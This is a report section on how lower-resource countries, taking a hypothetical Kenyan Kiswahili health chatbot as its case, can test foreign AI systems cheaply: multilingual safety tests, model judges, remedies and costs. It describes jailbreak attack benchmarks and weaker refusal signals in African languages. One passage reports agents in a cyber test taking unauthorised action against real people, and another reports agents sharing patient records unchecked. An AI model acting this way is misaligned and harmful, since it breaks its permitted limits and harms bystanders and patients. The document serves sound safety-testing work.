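The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run. The model in the Network's pilot has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which requires at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the prices in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, those chips would cost $220,000 to $330,000, not counting electricity, cooling and maintenance staff. Compressed versions and smaller models need far less memory.

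A donor can give an institute chips, money to rent them or credits for a cloud service. When Adan and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence, they count a research grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. An institute that relied on a cloud company's credits would be in an awkward position if it had to criticise that company's model. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a future African institute secure advanced computing power to test frontier models. The institute would also need to pay engineers to keep the machines working.

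### The UK–Kenya partnership

Britain's partnership with Kenya shows that countries can cooperate on AI without transferring the ability to test it. In June 2024 a Kenyan delegation that included two members of parliament visited British government departments, universities, start-ups and civil society groups. In *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies*, ACTS, a Nairobi research organisation that helped to arrange the visit, describes the plans that followed. It hoped the two countries would work together on AI standards and on a definition of AI safety suited to Kenya. The plans also included a "Kenya Emerging Tech Institute and Action Lab", which might be twinned with British bodies such as the AI safety institute.

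The partnership did lead to joint projects. Kenyan and British researchers worked on health care, data management and public services through the UK–Kenya AI Challenge, with funding from the British High Commission and the Foreign Office. At a London workshop in March 2025, they discussed the difficulty of making AI diagnostic tools comply with government health rules and obtaining official recognition, as ACTS's *How Kenya and the UK are Shaping Responsible AI Innovation* reports. This experience is useful to Kenyan officials who will later have to judge such tools.

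But the projects built AI systems, and ACTS does not mention any training in how to test them. It also does not report that the planned institute opened or that the twinning took place. The director of ACTS, Tom Ogada, said the time to carry out the projects had been short and stressed that the partnerships should continue. Judging from these accounts, the partnership transferred contacts and experience of joint research, but the help with safety testing was still only planned.

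Twinning would still be a good idea if Kenyan staff went on secondment to London and then ran joint tests from Nairobi, with a British colleague available by video call.

### Lessons from nuclear fuel and vaccines

Several older schemes spread technology to countries that could not easily develop or buy it. Two examples are the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions both in its proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership that would give more countries access to advanced AI.

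The fuel bank holds a reserve of uranium for countries whose normal supply fails, so it is useful only to a country that already has a reactor and people to run it. Similarly, guaranteed access to a frontier model would help Eswatini very little until it had testers. But it could protect testers who already depend on a model. For example, developers might agree to keep old versions available so that an institute could repeat an important test after a newer model came out.

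The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which works in fields such as cancer treatment, is closer to what a new safety institute needs because it combines equipment with training and expert visits. A hospital that receives a radiotherapy machine but no physicist cannot use it safely. Similarly, a testing server needs someone who can run it and a budget for repairs.

Gavi offers better evidence on what lasts once donor support ends. It negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine manufacturers, and expects governments to pay a growing share of the cost as their countries become richer. More than a dozen countries have moved off its main support, but vaccination rates later slipped in some of them, and Gavi began offering help to former recipients. A donor to a safety institute could copy the gradual increase in local funding, but should check on the institute after the grant ends. Testing is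 also harder to pass on than vaccination, because testers have to keep learning as models change, while a health service can give the same injection for years.

Ho and colleagues doubt that their proposed partnership would do much for development. They argue that the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone" and include education, infrastructure and a lack of local businesses that could use the technology. Overcoming these obstacles would be expensive, and other kinds of aid might do more good. They also worry that sharing powerful models widely would spread dangerous abilities.

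The first doubt applies strongly to safety institutes, but building a testing team is a much smaller task than spreading AI through an economy. A dozen well-trained people could make a difference to what a government buys. The second doubt matters less for a set of test questions about child health than for a model without safeguards or a tool that automatically attacks safeguards. Donors could share ordinary tests freely and require stronger security for such models and tools.

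### Imported tools and imported priorities

Critics object that foreign tools can lead an institute to work on other countries' problems. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that safety institutes concentrate on frontier models and have no tools for the AI systems that already decide who gets welfare, health care or farm credit in poorer countries. This overstates the case, since the Network has tested for fraud and leaks of personal information in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. But the criticism applies well to Inspect, which tests language models by giving them prompts. To find out whether a welfare program wrongly rejects widows, an auditor needs the program's past decisions and the applicants' true circumstances, and may find ordinary statistical software more useful.

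Ready-made tests can also shape an institute's agenda without anyone intending it. An institute with 200 free evaluations, many of them on coding or general reasoning, can quickly fill its first annual report. A test of Chichewa-language advice on cassava disease would take months to write and add only one row to that report. The simplest protection is for the institute to choose its first few questions with ministries and the public before looking at the toolkit's list of tests.

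The licences only partly free an institute from depending on the tools' maintainers. An institute in Lusaka can keep and modify its own copy of Inspect or Moonshot, even if the British or Singaporean government loses interest. But software needs regular repairs as developers change their services, and a small team could not maintain its own version for long. The institute also has limited influence over the shared version. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that maintains the Inspect Evals library, now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults or list tests that they host themselves.

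Almost every lower-resource country would do better to use an existing testing toolkit than to build its own. Building one would use up the time of its few programmers and make its results harder to compare with those of other institutes. The time saved can go to local questions and annotators. One member of staff should contribute fixes to the shared code, both to learn how it works and to gain some say in its future. The institute can also store its questions and answers as simple tables, so that it can move them to another toolkit if necessary.

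Dependence on developers is harder to reduce. A company can withdraw a model, change its price or refuse early access, even if the testing software has an open licence. An institute can protect itself a little by repeating its most important tests on a stored copy of an open-weight model.

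## Testing and adapting foreign AI systems for local use

With testers, software and access to a model, an institute can start to find out whether a foreign AI system is safe for people in its own country. In a hypothetical case, a foreign company offers Kenya's health ministry a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Kiswahili by text message. The company has tested it carefully in English, and the ministry asks the institute whether to buy it.

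The institute would first list the ways the chatbot could harm Kenyan patients. It would write or translate prompts (the messages testers send) to test for those harms, and ask native speakers to check the wording. Then it would run the prompts, score the answers, have the worst faults fixed or the chatbot's use restricted, and repeat the test. Once patients were using the chatbot, the institute would keep checking a sample of their conversations.

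### What a test in English misses

The ministry would learn less from the company's English results than it might expect. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) compared how two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complete the same sentences in English and Swahili (Kiswahili). They wrote 4,900 English openings such as "A [member of a group] tends to...", covering nine characteristics including race, religion, age and disability. They then machine-translated the openings into Swahili and collected 19,600 completions across both models and languages.

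Overall, the models produced stereotypes about equally often in both languages. GPT-5.2 did so in 43.4% of English completions and 44.8% of Swahili ones, and Gemini in about 38% of both. But for race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Neutral stereotypes made up 40% of Gemini's stereotypes in Swahili, twice the share in English. For more than half of the prompts, the English and Swahili completions did not have similar meanings. For a prompt about what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini's English completion was that she was bossy or difficult, and its Swahili completion was that she had perhaps been lucky or had help.

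GPT-5.2 also refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. The sentences were harmless, so these refusals were mistakes, and Swahili speakers arguably got the better service. But the model may react to particular English words more than to the meaning of a request. If so, it could also comply with Swahili requests that it should refuse, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Translation errors can hardly explain a difference of 169 to zero, but Zhang and colleagues go slightly too far in considering the result entirely independent of translation quality, because the machine translation garbled the names of some groups.

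Measurements of activity inside open-weight models give some support to this worry. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they processed harmful and safe English prompts, and treated the average difference as the signal for refusing. They then measured how much of this signal appeared when the models processed harmful prompts in Swahili, Hausa, Twi and Amharic. In most cases it was less than 10%. For Swahili, a Llama model kept about 27% of the signal, while in a Mistral model the signal pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

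These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and a weak internal signal does not show how often a model would give a dangerous answer. But the gap between Llama and Mistral is a good reason to test the exact model the ministry's chatbot uses, because a good Swahili result for one model is weak evidence about another of similar size.

### Listing local harms

The institute can draw up its list of harms with nurses, community health workers and patients in a few days. Standard tests for medical AI are a poor starting point because many resemble examinations for doctors. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* points out that community health workers with narrow training, few drugs and little diagnostic equipment often deliver frontline care in poorer countries. An AI system may get full marks on an examination question for recommending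 a same-day blood test, even though a patient in a village without a laboratory couldn't follow that advice.

Other harms depend on religion or custom. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* describes a test of chatbots in Arabic and English on how people with diabetes should take their medicines during the fasting month. Of 276 answers, 30 (11%) conflicted with the medical guideline or were unsafe. ChatGPT was slightly more accurate in Arabic and Gemini in English, so accuracy in one language was not a reliable guide to accuracy in the other. Many people on Kenya's coast are Muslim and could ask the ministry's chatbot the same questions.

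Chatbots can also make different kinds of mistakes in different languages. According to *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, chatbots answering in English tended to recommend services that did not fit the local health system, while in Chinese they recommended unproven treatments. A tester who had seen only the English answers would have written prompts to check for unsuitable services and could have missed the unproven treatments.

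A first list for the Kiswahili chatbot might include these harms:

| Possible harm | A patient's message | A safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A baby is hot and has stopped feeding | Tells the family to go to a clinic at once |
| Advice that ignores local practice | A man who uses insulin wants to fast during Ramadan | Tells him to plan his doses with a clinician first |
| Advice people can't follow | A woman has had a cough for a month and lives far from a hospital | Suggests a service she can reach |
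| Leaked information | A man asks for his wife's test results | Refuses |
| Needless refusal | A teenager asks how contraceptives work | Explains accurately |

If the chatbot can look up patients' files, leaks need special attention. Seah and colleagues report that in the Kiswahili part of the International Network's test of AI agents, even the safer agent complied with requests to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

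The ministry and the institute should agree before the test which failures would rule the chatbot out, because a missed emergency could kill a child while a wrong clinic opening time is only a nuisance. If they decide after seeing the results, the company will be tempted to argue that its product's failures were unimportant.

### Writing and checking the prompts

Kenya already has good material for building local tests. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 clinical scenarios, taken from a Kenyan collection of 5,107 that covers 12 areas of nursing. Physicians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The institute could ask for permission to rewrite some of the remaining scenarios as the sort of messages patients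 send in Kiswahili.

Translating prompts is quick, but it can change what they test without anyone noticing. When the International Network tested models in Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, native speakers found unnatural phrasing, wrong tenses and invented words throughout the Swahili prompts. A medical translator working from an English textbook could make a subtler mistake by choosing a formal term for convulsions in a child, when a worried parent on the coast may write *degedege*, a common word for them.

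Oppong and colleagues used a two-stage method that an institute could copy. Native speakers corrected a machine translation, then rewrote each prompt as people in their community would put it and checked one another's work. The literal and rewritten versions produced very similar internal activity in the models, and rewriting sometimes strengthened the refusal signal and sometimes weakened it. An accurate translation may therefore be nearly good enough for testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Rewriting matters more for ordinary health questions, where the institute needs to know whether the chatbot understands patients who misspell words, mix in English or use Nairobi slang.

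At least two native speakers who did not write the prompts should check them, preferably one from the coast and one from inland. They can mark each prompt as natural, awkward or wrong, and the writers can replace those marked wrong.

### Existing tests in African languages

Ready-made tests could save some of this work, but most were written for other purposes. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, and IrokoBench, which relies on human translators, mainly measure what models can do. Uhura, from the African research community Masakhane, is closer to safety testing but consists of translated English benchmarks. Adan and colleagues warn that a low score on a test adapted from English may reflect problems with the adaptation as much as with the model. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) offers 8,400 debate prompts in seven languages, including Swahili,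 on women's rights, religion, terrorism and development. These prompts could reveal prejudice in a school chatbot but have little to do with medicine.

The newer *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile phone operators' association GSMA, focuses on safety. Its 4,216 tests come from a competition that GSMA supported on the data science platform Zindi. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, prompts designed to make a model behave harmfully, often through role play or indirect requests. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several AI models score each remaining attack, and kept only those that worked consistently.

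About a third of the tests are in Swahili, and 7.7% concern unsafe medical advice. If the medical tests are spread evenly across the languages, about 110 of them are in Swahili. Those tests would be a useful addition to the institute's own prompts, though native speakers should check them first, since model judges did much of the selection.

The GSMA's account of the benchmark gives no scores for individual models, so the ministry would have to run the tests to choose between chatbots. Even then, the score would not predict how often ordinary patients get bad advice. The organisers selected prompts because they had made models fail, so the failure rate will be much higher than in normal use. The benchmark is better for finding weak points and checking whether a repair has worked.

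### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of prompts in English and the institute wants to know whether it does worse in Kiswahili. With only a few prompts, chance could easily hide a large difference. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist (5% significance) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). To distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%, the number of prompts needed in each language is roughly

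*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Smaller differences need many more prompts. Telling 5% from 7% would take about 2,200 in each language.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Twenty questions, each in 21 slightly different wordings, make 420 prompts, but the chatbot tends to pass or fail all versions of a question together, so they contain much less information than 420 separate questions. But if the institute asks the same questions in both languages, it can compare the answers pair by pair, which usually takes fewer prompts.

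The 430 prompts also cover only one overall comparison. An institute that wanted equally firm conclusions about emergencies, medicines and privacy would need about 430 for each. For the most serious harms, counting failures makes more sense than comparing languages. Even if the chatbot passes all 300 emergency prompts in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, or 1,000 bad answers in 100,000 emergencies.

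### The Network's multilingual test

The fullest public example of such a test comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where Singapore and Japan led the work on languages. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* gave the first results in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

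The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. They took 699 prompts from three existing collections, covering five kinds of harm: jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards (251 prompts), privacy (148), and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations (100 each). Members produced more than 6,000 new translations, though the translations for some languages covered only part of the set.

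Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on two models, which Vij and colleagues call A and B without revealing which is which. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers from the member institutes then marked the same answers, and their verdict counted wherever they disagreed with the model.

On average across the languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% worse than the best other language for Model A and about 14% worse for Model B.

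| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked on one model 64% of the time, compared with 26% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Both models handled only about two thirds of jailbreaks safely |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
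| French | 8.3% | On average within about one percentage point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points |
| Malay | 5% or less | Models sometimes drifted into Indonesian |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | One model answered half the prompts entirely in English |
| English | 5% or less | Weaker on privacy than some other languages |

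Small differences in this exercise may be due to chance. With 100 prompts per language, as in three of the five categories, a test would detect a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% only about a quarter of the time. The results come from a single run per language, and often only one or two people marked the answers. Both models are now old. The exercise is therefore more useful for showing how models fail than for predicting how often the ministry's chatbot would fail.

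Kenya's team found several failures in models' Kiswahili answers that would matter in a clinic. The models mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question instead of answering it, or answered a different question. Some answers opened with a legal warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions. One answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

The Telugu results raise a problem with the scoring. Many answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. This may be reasonable when somebody asks for help with a crime. But if a mother asks about her feverish baby and the chatbot replies about a film star, the baby could die because she didn't get the advice she needed, even though the reply contains nothing harmful.

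A health test should therefore score safety, usefulness and language separately. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) does this for Hausa. Its safety scale includes local guidelines on sensitive topics, its usefulness scale records whether the model helped fully, partly or not at all, and its language scale covers coherence, tone and unnecessary switching into English. For the Kiswahili chatbot, the institute could also fail any answer that misses an emergency, however fluent it is.

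### When a model marks the answers

Human marking is slow, so testers often use a model as a judge to mark answers. In the Network's test, the judge's scores looked fairly similar across languages, but native speakers who checked them found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. The judge and the native speakers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then went on to help, because the judge often took the warning as sufficient. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals in the middle of an answer, although indirect refusals are normal and polite in that language.

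Japan's team published enough detail to show how the judge's errors affect a failure rate. On one set of 400 prompts, human markers found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other. The judge caught 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, and did not wrongly flag any of the 689 acceptable answers. An institute relying on the judge alone would have reported failure rates of about 10% and 3%, compared with about 20% and 8% from the human markers.

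The judge's low disagreement rate in Kiswahili is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Japan's team, the human markers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In the later test of AI agents, the organisers kept those verdicts separate from the marking sheets, and disagreement in Kiswahili rose to about 40%. The agent tasks were also harder to mark, so hiding the verdicts explains at most part of the rise. The institute should still hide them, since doing so costs nothing.

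Evidence from health care is closer to the ministry's problem. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared how five model judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge, a Claude model, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out important information. Gemini was too lenient on most criteria and GPT-5 too harsh. Combining several judges raised the best result to five criteria. None of the judges recognised demographic bias in any of about 3,000 answers, although local clinicians did. Most judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

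The clinicians also disagreed considerably with one another, and less consistently trained markers might disagree even more. Williams and colleagues gave the model judges simple instructions, so a prompt containing Rwandan clinical guidelines might have made them agree more with the clinicians. They also mention a more favourable study, OpenAI's HealthBench, in which a model matched doctors on every criterion. Its markers had a checklist for each question, with items such as the medicine and dose a good answer must name. The Kenyan institute could write similar checklists in Kiswahili, which would make marking easier for both nurses and model judges.

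Training a judge on several languages may also help. *M-Prometheus* (2025), a paper on a family of open judges, reports that GPT-4o judged 46% of a set of Swahili safety items correctly, while the largest M-Prometheus model judged 95% correctly. But the smallest got only 38% right, so training in several languages does not guarantee a good judge. Newer general models are probably better than GPT-4o, but the institute would still have to check any judge on its own health questions.

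### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An institute that knows how often its judge makes mistakes can correct the overall failure rate. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the chatbot's failures and clears 95% of its good answers, so that it wrongly flags the other 5%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will flag a share of answers equal to

0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.75 × *p*

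If the judge flags 12% of answers, then *p* = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 9%. Of 1,000 answers, about 93 would be real failures. The judge would catch 75 of them, miss 19 (after rounding) and wrongly flag 45 good answers.

The correction makes the chatbot look better here, but it depends heavily on the judge's accuracy in Kiswahili. If the judge caught only half of the failures, the same 12% would imply a true rate of about 16%. A judge that performs worse in Kiswahili than in English can also make the Kiswahili chatbot look safer than it is by missing more failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on social media posts, it correctly classified whether a post described something stressful 90% of the time in English and 82% in Kiswahili, although poor translations may explain part of the difference.

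The institute therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy in Kiswahili, on answers from this chatbot. The Japanese judge caught 51% of one model's failures and 37% of the other's, so a figure from one system may not apply to the next. Nurses could mark a random sample of the answers the judge flagged and another of those it cleared. The second sample is the only way to find out how many failures the judge missed, and it has to be fairly large because failures among the cleared answers should be rare.

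For a first test of 430 prompts, the institute may not need a model judge. At three minutes an answer, one nurse could mark everything in about 22 hours. It would be better to have two nurses mark separately and a doctor settle disagreements. The judge becomes useful later, when the institute has to repeat the test after every update. Even then, a person should keep reading every answer about an emergency, because a corrected average does not identify which failures the judge missed.

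### Fixing or restricting the chatbot

Suppose the test finds that the chatbot misses one emergency in ten and often slips into English. The institute can recommend several remedies, but usually cannot impose them. Who can apply each remedy depends on who controls the model, the service around it and the contract:

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the developer | Anyone; only the developer can make the change | Very low for the institute | The developer may be slow or refuse |
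| Limits on use | The ministry or clinics | Low, but the chatbot becomes less useful | Patients may ignore the limits |
| Purchasing conditions | The ministry, before it signs | Low to moderate, for legal advice and tests | A large company may walk away |
| Filters | Whoever runs the service | Moderate, with regular upkeep | Can miss dangers or block good answers |
| Local fine-tuning | Anyone holding the model's weights, or a customer if the developer offers it | Highest, for data, specialists and computing | Can weaken safeguards |

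Asking the developer to correct the model is always worthwhile, because a correction can benefit every Kiswahili speaker who uses it. The request should include the prompts that failed, the model's answers, a good Kiswahili answer to each prompt, and the exact model version. A general promise that the fault is fixed is not enough, because the developer may have made and checked the correction in English. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), methods that reduce bias when trained in English do not carry over reliably to other languages.

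The fastest remedy is to limit how the chatbot is used. The ministry could launch it only for questions about clinic hours, vaccination dates and nutrition, and send everything else to a nurse. It could also limit the languages in which the chatbot answers questions. The Network's Telugu tester thought that models should usually reply that they do not understand a language if nobody has tested them properly in it, but they hardly ever did. A chatbot that replied this way to messages in Dholuo or Somali, and gave a telephone number, would be safer than one that guessed. These limits would most hurt people with no nearby clinic, because they have the fewest other places to ask.

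The ministry could use the purchase contract to set a maximum failure rate in Kiswahili and to require the company to correct dangerous faults within a fixed number of days and announce changes to the model in advance. The contract should also specify the number of test prompts. A measured failure rate of 5% on 430 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 7%, and an estimate from 50 prompts would be too imprecise to be of much use.

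A filter checks messages before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the patient. To catch emergencies the model might miss, a simple filter could look for words such as *degedege* and tell the family to go to a clinic, without waiting for the model. More complex filters use a second model, which may have the same weakness in Kiswahili as the first. Filters can also be too strict. One that blocked every message mentioning sex would leave the teenager's question about contraceptives unanswered.

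Some faults can be fixed just by giving the model a better standing instruction. Singapore's testers suggested adding a request to reply in Malay to each prompt, to stop models from switching to English or Indonesian. The company could try the same in Kiswahili in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do this before paying for new training.

### Why an adapted model needs its own test

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Organisations in East and West Africa already do this for health. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) describes UlizaLlama, a question-answering model from Jacaranda Health that was fine-tuned on a Kiswahili translation of a well-known set of instructions and answers. The Nigerian organisation HelpMum adapted one of Meta's Llama models to give advice on pregnancy and vaccination, using public health guidance and anonymised chatbot conversations.

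Such training can improve a model's Kiswahili and teach it local guidelines, but it can also weaken the safeguards that the original developer built in. Training on new examples changes the same parameters that the developer adjusted during safety training. If the examples consist of thousands of helpful answers and hardly any refusals, the model may become more likely to answer any request, even when none of the examples is harmful. There is no sign that UlizaLlama or HelpMum's models have this fault, but a buyer could not rule it out from the original model's safety tests.

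The institute should therefore treat the fine-tuned chatbot as a new product and repeat the whole test, including the prompts that the original passed. It should retest the original at the same time, with the same markers and settings, so that any difference can be attributed to the fine-tuning. The people who did the fine-tuning should not see the final prompts.

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), HelpMum's own evaluation, compared HelpMum's models with the original Llama model. Independent Nigerian physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had produced them. This was another sensible protection, because several authors work for HelpMum and their hopes for the product could have affected the marks.

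Other remedies also need a second test, though sometimes a smaller one. After adding the emergency filter, the institute could test the chatbot on new emergency prompts and a set of harmless questions. If missed emergencies fell from 10% to 2% but the chatbot sent every patient with a mild headache to hospital, crowded clinics would soon ask the ministry to switch it off. The filter's designers could then narrow the list of words and try again.

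### Watching the chatbot in use

Good test results from before launch can quickly go out of date. A model that has answered a question safely can later give an unsafe answer, even if the model hasn't changed, so Williams and colleagues call for constant monitoring. The company may also replace the model behind the chatbot, and patients will ask about things nobody thought to test, such as a cholera outbreak or a new vaccine.

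A nurse could read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week, after the company has removed names and telephone numbers. At that rate, it would take almost nine weeks to collect the 430 needed to detect a doubling of failures from 5 to 10%. Weekly reading is better for finding new kinds of failure, which the institute can turn into prompts for the next test. To catch a sudden change, the institute should rerun a fixed set of prompts whenever the company updates the model, and once a month in case the company doesn't announce an update.

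Patients and clinics can report failures much sooner if they have an easy way to do it. The chatbot could end each conversation by asking whether the advice was useful, and nurses could report patients who arrived late because of what it told them. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since most people never complain and the worst-affected patients may be unable to. But three reports in a week that the chatbot missed convulsions would be a good reason to switch off its medical advice while the institute investigates. The contract should let the ministry do this immediately, without first proving that the chatbot was at fault.

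## Working with little computing power and money

An institute could test the Kenyan health ministry's hypothetical chatbot from an ordinary laptop, because the developer's servers do the heavy computing. The institute would pay only for the answers. Other safety research needs machines that few lower-resource countries own. Most of the tests a small institute would want to run are as cheap as the chatbot test, so it will probably spend far more on salaries than on computing. Salaries are also harder to fund, because they must be paid every month for as long as the institute exists.

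### Which tasks need the most compute

Testing a model by sending it questions over an API takes the least equipment. Testing an AI agent over an API also leaves the heavy computing to the developer, but the institute has to give the agent separate computers to work on and keep it confined to them. Even experienced testers can fail at this. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An institute with one security specialist should not connect agents in such tests to the open internet.

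The institute needs to buy or rent AI chips if it wants to run a model itself. Running the 405-billion-parameter model in the International Network's pilot test takes at least 11 chips, which would cost $220,000 or more to buy. Renting is much cheaper for occasional use. A high-end chip costs about ₹150 ($1.70) an hour under India's public scheme, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. International cloud companies charge up to $4.10 an hour for one widely used chip. Renting 11 chips would cost between $19 and $45 an hour at these prices. Even at the higher price, a team that used them 40 hours a week could rent for more than two years before spending $220,000.

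Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes when the model runs, but around 16 during fine-tuning with a standard method, because the computer also has to store how each parameter should change and a record of earlier changes. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters this way takes 128 gigabytes, or two large chips, and the 405-billion-parameter model would need 81 chips. Methods that need less memory leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, which can make it possible to fine-tune the smaller model on one chip.

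Studying a model's internals can take less computing power than fine-tuning. Oppong and colleagues measured refusal signals in African languages using models with seven or eight billion parameters, which fit on a single chip. The same work on a very large model would need at least as many chips as running that model.

Sastry and colleagues point out that training is the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time to train a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Safety institutes do not need to train a model to test it.

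| Task | Equipment | Rough cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt test over an API | A laptop | $300 to $2,000 a test |
| Test of AI agents over an API | Isolated computers for the agents | About $10 an attempt, more for long tasks |
| Running a 405-billion-parameter model | At least 11 chips | $19 to $45 an hour |
| Studying a model's internals | One chip for a small model, 11 or more for a very large one | From $2 an hour |
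| Fine-tuning every parameter | Two chips for a small model, 81 for a very large one | $3 to $330 an hour |
| Training a very large model | Thousands of chips | Over $50 million |

### What one prompt test costs

Suppose the institute wants a firm comparison of seven kinds of harm in two languages. It needs about 430 prompts for each kind of harm in each language, or roughly 6,000 in total. If it runs each prompt five times to see how much the answers vary, and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens, the test uses about 30 million tokens. That would cost about $300 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

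Real prices are more complicated, because developers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. eesel AI's *GPT-5.6-Cyber alternatives*, a software company's blog post from August 2026, lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If each exchange consists of a 200-token question and an 800-token answer, the questions cost $60 and the answers cost $1,200. A model judge at the same prices would add about $500, assuming it reads every exchange with brief instructions and gives a short verdict. The total is about $1,800, which is six times the first estimate but still modest.

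People cost more than computing. Two annotators who each spend three minutes on one answer per prompt need 600 hours between them, and their pay exceeds the whole computing bill unless they earn less than $3 an hour. Their pay comes to $3,000 at an assumed $5 an hour and $12,000 at $20, which might be closer to a doctor's rate. Writing or translating the prompts and checking them takes another 1,000 hours at ten minutes a prompt, though the institute can reuse the prompts next year if it keeps them private.

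Several methods can reduce computing costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The researchers used 100 to 200 times less computing and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

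A small institute can't copy these savings directly. The shorter version of MMLU depends on knowing which questions best separate strong models from weak ones, and nobody has that information for a new test in Dholuo. A ministry also needs to know about rare but serious failures, not only which chatbot ranks first. If a chatbot mishandles one emergency in 200, a test with 100 questions will probably miss the problem.

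The HELM researchers suggested running a short test on every model and the full test only on the best candidates, which would suit a ministry choosing among six chatbots. Fully testing all six would take 3,600 hours of marking. Giving each one 100 prompts first and fully testing only the best two would cut that to 1,260 hours. The short test may rank chatbots with similar scores in the wrong order, so the institute should keep a third candidate if it is close behind.

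The institute can also stop repeating questions once it knows enough. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces optstop, a free tool that keeps running the questions whose results are still uncertain and stops the others. A question that the chatbot has answered the same way several times, for example, gets no more repeats. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper that describes the method, reports that it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in a test with 200 questions and ten repeats. Unlike the shortened MMLU, optstop needs no earlier results from other models.

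Even the lower figure would cut the $1,260 for the chatbot's answers to about $540. It would not reduce the cost of marking, since the annotators read only one answer per prompt. An institute that pays its annotators properly therefore saves more by choosing its prompts carefully than by running them fewer times.

### When tests get expensive

Agents can use far more tokens than chatbots because they work through a task in many steps. In cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If an agent solved 20% of tasks with 10 million tokens and 25% with 20 million, it would need about 80 million to reach 35%. A tester who sets a low limit to save money will therefore underestimate what a better-funded criminal could do with the same agent.

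The cost of each attempt is still manageable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the British institute paid about $10 an attempt on average and never more than $60. A set of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost around $5,000.

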